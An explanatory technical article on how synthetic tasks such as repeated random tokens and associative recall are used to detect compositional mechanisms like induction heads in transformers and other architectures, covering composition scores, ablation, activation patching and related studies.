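# Synthetic Tasks for Detecting Compositional Mechanisms in Transformer Models

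## What a compositional mechanism is and how a task can test for one

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, takes in text and predicts what comes next. Some predictions seem to require more than one step. For example, to name the capital of the country where a landmark is, a person would first work out the country and then recall its capital. A transformer may do the same, or it may have learned a direct link between the landmark and the capital, and its answer alone doesn't show which method it used.

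A compositional mechanism is an internal computation that produces an intermediate result (here the country) and uses it in a later step to reach the answer. Researchers often test a model for one with a small artificial task, made of random letters, digits or words, where they know exactly which steps the answer should require. They measure how often the model is right and examine the network's internals. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by studying its weights and internal activity.

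### The parts of a transformer

Text enters the model as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many interpretability studies use, the list has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Layers share information only through the stream, so layer 5 must read from it to use anything layer 1 computed. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means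 a more likely next token.

A standard transformer layer has two parts, attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each attention head lets a position read information from other positions. The MLP transforms the vector at each position without reading from any other. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot use each other's outputs, so a chain of dependent attention steps needs at least as many layers as it has steps.

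### Where a head reads and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues split the work of a head into two halves. One half sets which positions the head reads from. At position $i$ the head computes a query, $W_Q x_i$, from the residual stream $x_i$, and at every position $j$ up to $i$ it computes a key, $W_K x_j$. The attention score is the dot product of the two, scaled by the head's own width $d_{\text{head}}$ (64 in GPT-2 small):

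$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

A function called softmax then turns the scores for position $i$ into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1.

The other half sets what the head copies once it has its weights. The head writes to position $i$ the vector

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

where $W_V$ extracts a value from each position and $W_O$ writes the result back into the stream. The QK matrix thus governs where information comes from, and the OV matrix governs what moves. A researcher can study them apart. In a model without MLPs, one can record the attention weights in a first run and force the same weights in a second, and the logits then become a linear function of the input tokens.

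### Three ways in which heads compose

In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, the stream that a head reads holds only the token at each position and nothing from its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues show that such a model amounts to a table of word-pair statistics plus rules of the form "if *keep* occurred earlier and the current word is *in*, make *mind* more likely". These rules are crude because a head determines where to read separately from what to copy. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore also make "keep … in bay" more likely.

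A second layer changes this, since its heads also read what the first layer's heads wrote. Take the prompt

`k 7 m 2 t 9 m`

which consists of three letter–digit pairs and then one of the letters again. The right continuation is 2. Nothing in the token 2 marks it as the partner of m, but an early head can copy each letter one position forward, so that the stream at 2 comes to hold "2, preceded by m". A later head at the final position can then search for "preceded by m", find its match at 2 and copy the digit. (Researchers call a later head that works this way an induction head.) The task asks for a single lookup, or hop, yet the network needs two dependent attention steps to perform it.

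This is key composition, or K-composition. The appendix to *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) says that a later head composes with an earlier one through its query, key or value when the corresponding matrix reads from a subspace (a set of directions in the stream) that the earlier head has affected. For query composition, suppose the partner of k is the letter m and the partner of m is 2. One head could fetch m to the final position, and a later head could use that m in its query to search for the next pair. In value composition, the later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved. For example, two heads that each copy from the preceding position would together copy from two positions back. Elhage and colleagues describe such a pair as a single "virtual" head. Query and key composition instead change where the later head reads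 and allow much richer patterns.

The attention score itself shows where the earlier head comes in. Write the stream as $x_i = r_i + e_i$, where $e_i$ is the earlier head's output at position $i$ and $r_i$ is everything else. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, multiplies out the later head's score and gets exactly

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \underbrace{r_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j}_{\text{without the earlier head}} + \underbrace{r_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j}_{\text{K-composition}} + \underbrace{e_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j}_{\text{Q-composition}} + \underbrace{e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j}_{\text{both at once}}$$

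Value composition does not appear here, because it affects what the later head copies and leaves its scores alone.

The earlier head can only write what its OV matrix produces, so K-composition depends on the product of the later head's QK matrix and the earlier head's OV matrix. If the earlier head writes in directions that the later head's keys ignore, the product is close to zero and nothing gets through. Elhage and colleagues turn the size of the product into a measure of composition strength:

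$$C_K = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{late}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{early}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{late}} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{\text{early}} \rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Query composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{\text{late}}$, and value composition uses $W_{OV}^{\text{late}}$ instead. The measure runs from 0 to 1. Wang proves that its mean square for randomly oriented heads is $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the stream, so a typical chance value in GPT-2 small is about 0.036.

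The measure takes little compute because it needs only the weights, but it is weak evidence by itself. In GPT-2 small, Wang finds that 55% of eligible head pairs lie at least two standard deviations above chance on K-composition, and most of those pairs belong to no known circuit. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that a few strong directions can dominate the measure and that rescaling the weights changes it. In their test on a two-layer model where two early heads feed the same induction head, the measure was high for only one of them. Elhage and colleagues also had to correct their original diagram of composition in a two-layer model because a bug in their code had hidden some of the connections. Moreover, a high value shows only that a channel exists, not that the model uses it on a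 given prompt, a distinction Wang describes as "potential connectivity" versus "traffic".

### Designing a task that needs the steps

A diagnostic task has to be hard to solve without computing the intermediate result. In the three-pair prompt, the model has to find which digit is next to m in that prompt, because the query m alone does not determine the answer.

The task also needs random content, or the model could answer from memory. With three different letters, three different digits and a free choice of query, the small example allows 15,600 × 720 × 3 prompts, or about 34 million, and a larger vocabulary allows far more than a model could store. Elhage and colleagues tested induction heads on random tokens for the same reason, since knowing which words tend to follow which doesn't help there.

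The other pairs in the prompt are distractors. With only one pair, a model could always answer correctly by copying the only digit in the prompt. With three pairs and three different digits, a model that picks one of those digits at random scores 1/3, or 33%, without performing any lookup. Picking from all ten digits at random would score 10%. If the digits may repeat, a pick from the wrong pair sometimes matches the correct digit, so guessing scores 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/10) = 40%. Choosing a repeated digit whenever there is one raises this to 43%. Intermediate scores are hard to interpret because guessing can account for some or all of the correct answers. With different digits, a score of 60% could come from a model that performs the lookup on 40% of prompts and guesses on the rest, since 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6, or from one that never performs the lookup but has found a better way to guess.

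Finally, one parameter should set the number of steps, so that a researcher can lengthen the chain without changing the rest of the task. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) does this with short programs containing lines such as `b = 8` or `q = b`. The model has to give the value of a variable that is one to four assignments away from a number, and the four chain lengths occur equally often. The programs also contain irrelevant chains, some of them long, so that the model cannot rely on reporting the number at the end of the longest chain.

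Even that design allowed a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the intermediate steps the task was meant to require. Early in training, the model had learned only that the answer was a number, and its accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, mainly because the model had learned to report the number on the first line or, failing that, the second. This rule worked more than half the time because the program generator tended to put the starting value of long chains near the top. Accuracy passed 99.9% only much later in training.

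A task is compositional if its answer can be written as $g(f(x))$, regardless of how a network solves it. A network's mechanism is compositional if the network computes $f(x)$ as an intermediate step and uses it to produce the answer. Random content and distractors block the shortcuts that the task's designer anticipated, but a model may still learn others during training.

### Accuracy, signs and causal tests

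Accuracy is the easiest evidence to collect, but it cannot show how the model got its right answers. It can rule out a particular shortcut if the model scores above that shortcut's maximum, so researchers need to calculate beforehand what score guessing could achieve.

The next kind of evidence is an internal sign that accompanies the expected computation, most familiarly an attention pattern. If the later head puts nearly all its weight on 2 when the query is m, that fits the two-step account. But the pattern does not show how the head found the 2, so looking only at the later head would miss the earlier one it depends on. Attention weights can also mislead about how much a head moves. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) points out that a head adds up transformed vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight, so a large weight on a very short vector contributes almost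 nothing. Elhage and colleagues note that this happens in practice, since heads that find no match often attend to a default token whose value vector is small.

Another sign of a compositional mechanism is a readable intermediate result. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for one with the logit lens, a method that applies the model's final output matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers to see which words are already present. In the three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they could read off a word's antonym before the model gave the antonym's Spanish translation. When the same model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the lens did not reveal the director at earlier layers. Across their tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to the strength of the intermediate signal ($r^2 = 0.22$), so a good score on two-step questions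 is weak evidence that the model took two steps. However, a model might store the director in a form that the logit lens does not detect, or it might hold a readable antonym that plays no part in the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick accept that decoding a signal does not prove that the model uses it, and they also ran interventions.

Interventions test for causation. The simplest is ablation, in which a researcher removes or neutralises a component and measures how far performance falls. The researcher can set the component's output to zero or, somewhat better, to its average over many texts, since zero is an arbitrary value for the network. In the three-pair example, ablating the early head should leave the later head unable to tell the digits apart, and accuracy should drop towards 33%. Wang used averages to ablate thirty heads of GPT-2 small that had been grouped using only the model's weights.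 The model lost 94.7% of its ability to copy from earlier in a prompt of random tokens, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of thirty heads spread over the layers in the same way. The random sets test whether losing any thirty heads would do such damage.

Ablation removes everything a component carries, while activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, changes one thing at a time. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", and saves its internal activations. The researcher then runs the model on a similar prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and overwrites one chosen activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. The pair of prompts determines what the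 test can detect. For example, a patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would trace the language of the prompt instead of the landmark.

To test for a compositional mechanism, we patch the intermediate result. For example, the prompt `k 7 m 2 t 9 m` has the answer 2. Swapping the letters before 7 and 2 gives `m 7 k 2 t 9 m`, which has the answer 7. We run the model on the first prompt, but replace the early head's output at the 7 and at the 2 with its output at the same positions in the second prompt. If the model works in two steps, the 7 now carries the label "preceded by m", and the answer should switch to 7. A model that always reports the middle digit would still answer 2.

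The direction of a patch also determines what it tests. Putting activations from an altered prompt into the original run tests whether the original activations were necessary for the right answer, while putting activations from the original prompt into the altered run tests whether they are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can give different results. When an answer needs two components together, disturbing either one breaks it, but restoring only one may have no effect. They also describe path patching, which sends a patch to a single receiving component and leaves the rest of the network as it was. It is the most direct test of whether one head uses another's output. Its result can still depend on the choice of altered prompt and the quantity measured, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) found for activation patching in general in *Towards Best Practices of Activation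 Patching in Language Models*.

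## Repeated random tokens and the induction head

In one of the simplest tests for a compositional mechanism, the model reads a sequence of random tokens twice in a row, and the researcher checks how well it predicts the second copy. Suppose the sequence has 50 different tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. No model can predict the first copy, since any token may come next. Only a model that looks back at the first copy can predict the second, and it can do so almost from the start.

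A model that guesses at random from the 50 tokens of the first copy would be right 2% of the time, and one that also rules out tokens it has already seen twice would average 9%. A more serious shortcut is to copy the token exactly 50 positions earlier, without comparing any tokens. Training on ordinary text is unlikely to teach a model this rule, but training on the task itself might well do so, in which case the researcher should vary the distance between the copies.

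### Two heads that continue a pattern

Take four random letters and the start of their second copy:

`r k w d r k`

The right continuation is w. The circuit is the same as in the letter–digit prompt. An early head, the previous-token head, tags each position with the token before it, and the induction head attends to the position whose tag matches the current token. Here the current token is k, and the only match is the w in the first copy, which is tagged "preceded by k". Once the model has copied w, the same two steps produce d.

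The tag affects only where the induction head attends (key composition), so the rule works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred together in training.

A different pair of heads can do the same job. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism in GPT-2. The earlier head finds the previous k and copies its position, 2, to the final k. The later head uses that position in its query, shifted forward by one to 3, and attends to the w. Both circuits take two dependent steps, but a high score on the test doesn't show which one a model uses.

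### When induction heads appear in training

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues worked out the key-composition circuit in a two-layer model without MLPs. Olsson and colleagues then looked for induction heads in 34 models. Most had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and six were full-scale language models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a head as an induction head if, on repeated random tokens, it attended to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raised that token's logit (copying).

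The prefix-matching score is the average attention weight that a head puts on the right position in the first copy. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give a formula that, for a sequence of $n$ tokens shown twice, amounts to

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\; i-n+1}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. In the example above, $n$ is 4 and the final k is at position 6, so the formula looks up the weight on position 3, which is the w.

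Olsson and colleagues asked whether these heads explain a much broader ability, in-context learning, by which they mean that a model predicts better as a text goes on. Their in-context-learning score is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. (The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats.) Early in training, the loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this gap grew to about 0.4 nats, which means that the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

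Induction heads appeared in the same window. The change left a visible bump in the training loss, even though the loss averages over so many tokens that most new abilities don't show up in it. One-layer models formed no induction heads, and their loss curves had no bump. The changes in individual predictions are also consistent with induction heads. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, a model became better at completing "The Dursleys" after earlier mentions. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both previous uses of "Mrs".

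This timing is only a correlation, and Olsson and colleagues suggest another explanation. Models may first learn to compose layers during this window, in which case other composed heads would form alongside the induction heads and could account for part of the gain. They also had to date the change in the full-scale models from only 14 or 15 snapshots across training.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports causal evidence for small models, from more than 50,000 ablations that each removed one attention head and measured in-context learning again. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The reported ablations held every later head's attention pattern fixed. This isolates what a head copies, but it also means that removing the previous-token head could not change where the induction head attended. The ablations therefore show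 that induction heads matter for in-context learning, while the evidence that they depend on an earlier head comes mainly from analysis of the weights.

Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in the full-scale models, where the compute needed for a full set of ablations grows faster than model size. They accordingly rate the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as "strong, causal" in small attention-only models, "medium, causal" in small models with MLPs, and "medium, correlational" in large models.

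They also found that after the window, the score stayed near 0.4 nats whether the model had two layers or 13 billion parameters. Large models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so the score, which compares positions 50 and 500, does not capture it.

### Why a single attention layer fails

The input to a first-layer head at each position contains no information about the neighboring tokens. In `r k w d r k`, the head's attention score between the final k and the w therefore cannot depend on the k before the w, so a single layer has no direct way to identify w as the correct token to attend to.

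In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove a lower bound on the size of a one-layer transformer that solves the task. A transformer with $h$ heads, vectors of width $m$ and $p$ bits of precision can solve it on sequences of length $n$ only if $hmp = \Omega(n)$, so the product $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to the length.

The proof uses a known communication problem. Alice has a string of $k$ bits and Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit at position $i^*$ of her string. Because Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, her message must be at least $k$ bits long. If it were shorter, two different strings would lead to the same message, and Bob would give the wrong answer for one of them when $i^*$ is a position where they differ.

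A one-layer transformer that could do induction would give Alice and Bob a way to solve the puzzle. They build an input for it together. Alice's bits go in every second position. In front of each bit Bob puts a 0, except that he puts a question mark in front of the bit he needs, and the sequence ends with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob needs the second, the input is

`0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?`

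The token after the earlier question mark is 0, so the model's answer at the last position is the bit Bob needs.

At that last position, each head computes a weighted average of value vectors. The weights depend on the final question mark, which both players know, and on each of the other tokens separately. Alice can therefore work out her part of the average without knowing Bob's tokens. Let $Z_A$ be the total weight on Alice's positions before softmax rescales the weights to add up to 1, and let $r_A$ be the weighted average of the value vectors there. With $Z_B$ and $r_B$ for all the other positions, the head's output is

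$$\frac{Z_A\, r_A + Z_B\, r_B}{Z_A + Z_B}$$

For each head, Alice sends Bob $r_A$, which consists of $m$ numbers, and the logarithm of $Z_A$, which is one more. Bob knows everything else and can finish the computation. Sanford and colleagues show that a number of bits proportional to $p$ is enough for each of these numbers, so the whole message takes at most $C\,hmp$ bits for some constant $C$. It must also have at least $k$ bits, and the input has length $n = 2k+1$. It follows that

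$$hmp \;\geq\; \frac{k}{C} \;=\; \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

This argument fails for two layers. By the second layer, the vectors at Alice's positions already contain information about Bob's tokens, so she can no longer compute her part alone. Two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and precision that grows only logarithmically in $n$.

Under the bound, a very large single layer could still succeed by carrying the whole sequence to the last position and searching it in the step after attention. A layer with the 12 heads and 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, at 16 bits of precision, has an $hmp$ of about 147,000, so the theorem doesn't rule out success on a text of a thousand tokens. The small one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues had the same width and number of heads and formed no induction heads. Their failure therefore probably has more to do with what training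 can find than with what a layer of that size could represent.

One layer is enough if the architecture supplies the missing step. Olsson and colleagues changed the key at each position into a mixture of its own key and the previous one:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the share between 0 and 1. The key at w now contains part of the key of the preceding k, which is all the tag had to provide. One-layer models with these shifted keys went through the same abrupt change as deeper models, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. The communication argument doesn't cover this design, because the keys at Alice's positions now depend on Bob's tokens. Researchers therefore need to know how the architecture forms its keys before they can conclude from a good score that two attention layers worked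 together.

### How much of the behaviour two heads explain

The two-head account is a simplification even in a two-layer model. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a test in which his group replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference from removing the head. Making the induction head attend to exact matches, or to the first token when there were none, recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

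Causal scrubbing is a stricter test. The researcher specifies which paths through the network matter for a behaviour, then replaces the activations on all other paths with activations from an unrelated text. If the list of paths is correct and complete, the model should perform as well as before. Researchers applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, on ordinary text ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss on these texts was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the induction heads ran entirely on an unrelated text, so an explanation of the heads has to account for this increase of 0.053.

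The simple hypothesis, from the example with letters, is that the induction head's keys come only from the previous-token head and its queries and values come only from the tokens themselves. This hypothesis recovered 35% of the difference. (These scores can in principle exceed 100% or fall below zero, so they are not true shares.) The table gives the results for the queries, keys and values separately and then for all three together.

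| What the induction heads are assumed to use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head for keys, tokens for queries and values | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the full behaviour of the previous-token head and of heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
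| As in the third row, but with the copy-seeking heads treated, for queries, as if they read only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The queries were the weakest part of the simple hypothesis. Other first-layer heads change the residual stream at the final k before the induction head reads it, and the induction head searches using the tokens just before k as well as k itself. The hypothesis that scored 86% is more specific than the one that scored 91% because it replaces the changing attention of several heads with a fixed rule. The order of the two steps remains the same, but more than one early head contributes to the second step.

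### How varied the training patterns must be

A model that trains on repeated patterns may memorise them instead of learning to copy. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained small attention-only models on sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64. Each sequence contained two copies of a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens, with random tokens around them. The gap between the copies varied, so copying from a fixed distance would not work. Some tokens were much more common than others. In a separate test, all tokens were equally common and the segment had 25 tokens, so the models could not rely on token frequencies or familiar segment lengths.

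The two-layer model first predicted common tokens, which lowered its error on familiar data but not on the altered test. After about 2,000 training steps, both errors dropped sharply. At the same point, the directions the first-layer head writes to aligned with those the second-layer head reads to set its attention, as the two-step account predicts. A one-layer model trained on the same data never learned more than token frequencies.

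In that experiment every sequence had a new segment. Song and colleagues then drew the segments from a fixed pool. Reducing the pool from 1,000 to 750 segments made the model slower to learn the rule, and with fewer than 740 it failed to learn it within 20,000 steps. With a small pool it could instead memorise the segments and still score well on familiar data, although its attention patterns looked very different. The threshold of 740 applies to this model, vocabulary and length of training, but the risk of memorisation is general. If a test reuses patterns from training, a good score does not show whether the model copied the segments or memorised them.

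Induction heads depend on repetition in the training data as well as variety. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text with realistic word-pair statistics. They varied how often earlier tokens came up again and how often a repeated token had the same successor as before, which they call reliability. If either was too low, no induction heads formed, and reliability had more than twice the effect of how often tokens repeated. At a reliability of 0.1, induction heads never formed, however often tokens repeated, which makes sense because copying the earlier successor would be wrong nine times out of ten. On ordinary text, models with a context of 16 tokens or fewer did not form induction heads either, probably because such short stretches of text contain few repeated pairs.

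### The test in larger models

Every model with more than one layer in the 2022 study formed induction heads, so accuracy on repeated random tokens is of little use for ranking large models. The prompts can still show differences in how and when models learn to solve them.

Aoyama and colleagues used the prefix-matching score to date the emergence of induction heads. They trained GPT-2 models with 50 to 350 million parameters and examined published snapshots of the Pythia models, a family released for research on training, up to 7 billion parameters. The number of training tokens $N$ at which induction heads emerged followed a simple formula:

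$$N \approx e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, the number of sequences in each training update, and $C$ is the context size, the number of tokens in each sequence. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens for batches of 16 and about 407 million for batches of 512. But the larger batches need fewer updates, roughly 780 instead of 2,800. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986.

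Model size was the only factor that did not significantly improve the prediction. This doesn't prove that size has no effect, and Aoyama and colleagues note that current models are far larger than the ones they could examine. Still, if one model has induction heads at an early snapshot and a larger one does not, the reason may be a difference in batch size.

Models also differ in where the computation takes place. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, gave three models a sequence of 64 random tokens followed by the same sequence again. He slightly shrank one token's vector at the input and measured how much the residual stream changed at every later position. In the example with letters, disturbing the first w should affect the stream at the second k, where the model has to predict w. In his longer prompts, this position comes 63 places after the disturbed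 token, and the token's second copy comes 64 places after it.

In the early layers of Gemma-2-2B, the response within the second copy was strongest at a distance of 64 places, so the model had linked the two copies of the token but had not yet turned that link into a prediction. The peak moved to 63 mostly between layers 15 and 20, out of 26. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, it moved smoothly between about layers 15 and 30. In Llama-3.2-3B, it moved back and forth several times in the early layers before settling. Attention and MLPs contributed almost equally to the response in Gemma, whereas the original circuit had no MLPs. Luick's method adds up the effects of everything before a given layer, so it cannot identify the heads responsible, but it shows that models with the same signature in their last layer can reach it in different ways.

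Tests on random tokens can also find heads that have other functions in ordinary text. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 that helped translate between English, French and German. As the model wrote the translation, the head attended to the next word to be translated in the earlier sentence. Its copying score on random tokens was only 0.20, perhaps because later layers had to process its output further.

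Song and colleagues used the test to choose which heads to ablate. They ranked every head in a model by its attention on repeated random tokens, then compared the effect of removing the top-ranked heads with that of removing the same number at random. In Llama 2 70B, removing the top 250 heads cut accuracy on school mathematics problems, solved with written reasoning, from 59% to 1%, while removing random heads cut it to 50%. In Llama 3 70B, accuracy fell only from 89% to 86% when the top 150 heads were removed, but it fell to 51% when the top 250 were removed, compared with 87% for random heads. This is causal evidence at a scale where the 2022 study had only correlations, though it concerns particular tasks and not in-context learning as a whole.

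Removing heads shows that they matter, but not that they use what earlier heads wrote. Song and colleagues tested whether induction heads use the output of previous-token heads in GPT-2 and several larger models. They extracted a small set of shared directions from the induction heads' QK matrices, which in the larger models made up a twentieth of the residual stream's width. The previous-token heads write largely into the same directions. Accuracy at copying random tokens fell steeply when the researchers stopped a quarter of all heads from using these directions to compute attention, but fell only a little when those heads could use only these directions.

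Models depend on their induction heads more for some prompts than for others. Song and colleagues gave models examples that assigned objects to categories such as sport or plant, and removing the top 50 heads did little harm. Removing the same heads lowered accuracy significantly when arbitrary symbols replaced the category names. They suggest that the models can rely on memorised facts when the labels are familiar, but have to work out from the prompt what an arbitrary symbol stands for.

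## Associative recall and models that score alike but compute differently

An associative recall task gives a model a list of key–value pairs and then repeats one of the keys. For example, after

`A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C`

the model should answer 3, the value that followed C. A transformer can do this in two steps, with the same induction circuit that continues a repeated sequence. Some networks without standard attention reach nearly the same accuracy, which raises the question of whether they take the same steps.

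### Why designers of new architectures use it

A transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. Researchers have proposed architectures that need less. A state space model such as Mamba reads the text in order and keeps a fixed-size summary, called its state. A convolution mixes each token with the tokens at set distances before it. Either design may fail to retain or find a detail that the model needs later, and associative recall is a quick way to test for this.

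Early associative recall tests were too easy. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text to compare transformers with gated convolutions, which combine convolutions with elementwise multiplication. The best gated convolutions had a perplexity ($e$ raised to the average loss, where lower is better) up to 2.1 points worse than the transformers. On average, 82% of the gap came from tokens that completed a word pair from earlier in the same text, although these were only 6.4% of all tokens. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted these tokens better than a convolutional model twenty times its size. Yet the same convolutional designs had solved the existing recall tests perfectly.

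Those tests had a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens and a single query at a fixed position. *Zoology* introduced a version with many queries and 8,192 vocabulary items. A small example is

`A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?`

with the answers 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The second C comes 8 positions after the first, but the second B comes 16 positions after the first. A convolution gives each distance the same weight whatever the tokens are, so it can't look back 8 positions for C and 16 for B. Attention computes its weights from the tokens and has no such difficulty. In *Zoology*, two-layer transformers of width 64 solved the task at every length up to 512 tokens, while two-layer gated convolutions needed a width at least as large as the sequence length.

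Transformers score at or near the maximum on the many-query task so reliably that *Rodimus* (2024), which proposes another efficient architecture, leaves them out of its comparison. Researchers still use the task to test newer designs, including those in *Memory by Design* (2026).

### Restoring the key in three places

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) asked whether architectures that do well on associative recall use the same mechanism. (This is Aryaman Arora, not Simran Arora of *Zoology*.) They trained two-layer models from scratch on prompts with 32 key–value pairs and a single query, drawing keys and values from separate parts of an 8,192-item vocabulary. They used five model widths from 16 to 256 and tuned the learning rate for each architecture.

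The seven architectures were:

- Attention, the standard transformer
- Based, which has a convolution over a few tokens in one layer and linear attention, a cheaper variant, in the next
- Mamba and DeltaNet, which keep a state of fixed size
- H3, Hyena and BaseConv, which rely on gating and convolutions

To see how each model worked, Arora and colleagues used activation patching. They first corrupted the key. In the small example, this could give

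`A 2 K 3 F 9 D 1 C`

where the final C no longer matches anything. They then ran the model on the corrupted prompt, but at one position they replaced the activation between the two layers with the one from the original prompt. What they learned depended on where this brought back the right answer.

If restoring the activation at the value (the 3) is enough, the first layer had already copied the key there for the second layer to find. Arora and colleagues call this induction. If the activation at the query (the final C) is enough, the first layer did the lookup alone and had already brought the needed information to the end of the prompt. If the activation at the key is enough, the information had not yet moved, and the second layer did the whole lookup. They call the last two cases direct retrieval.

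The table gives the average probability of the correct answer at width 256, in percent. A model that chose at random from the 32 values in the prompt would score about 3%.

| Architecture | Original prompt | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
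| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Attention reached about 100% at every width from 32 upwards. Based reached its best score, 98.9%, at width 128. Both recovered fully at the value and not at all at the query, whereas Mamba and DeltaNet did the reverse. H3 and BaseConv never learned the task at any width, so their results are weak evidence about mechanism.

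Even two models of the same architecture can compute differently. Mamba scored 74% at width 32 and 79% at width 64, but the narrower model recovered at the key and the wider one at the query, so the lookup had moved from the second layer to the first.

### Two steps inside one layer

On this evidence, Mamba does not seem to build an intermediate result. However, the test examined only activations between layers, so it could not detect two steps within a single layer.

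Each Mamba layer has two parts that move information between positions. A short convolution first mixes each token with the three before it, and the state space component then updates its state and reads from it. Arora and colleagues retrained the models with shorter convolutions. Mamba still learned the task when the convolution covered two tokens, the current one and the one before. When it covered only the current token, or when they removed it, performance fell to near zero. The Based model also failed when they replaced its short convolution with a long one.

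They then repeated the restoration test inside the layers, directly after the convolution. Ten of their trained Mamba models performed well enough to examine. In one, the convolution moved the key to its value, as in a transformer. In the other nine, the first layer's convolution moved the key one position further, to the next key. In the small example, the activation at F would contain both C and 3, and the state space component could use this pairing when C appeared again.

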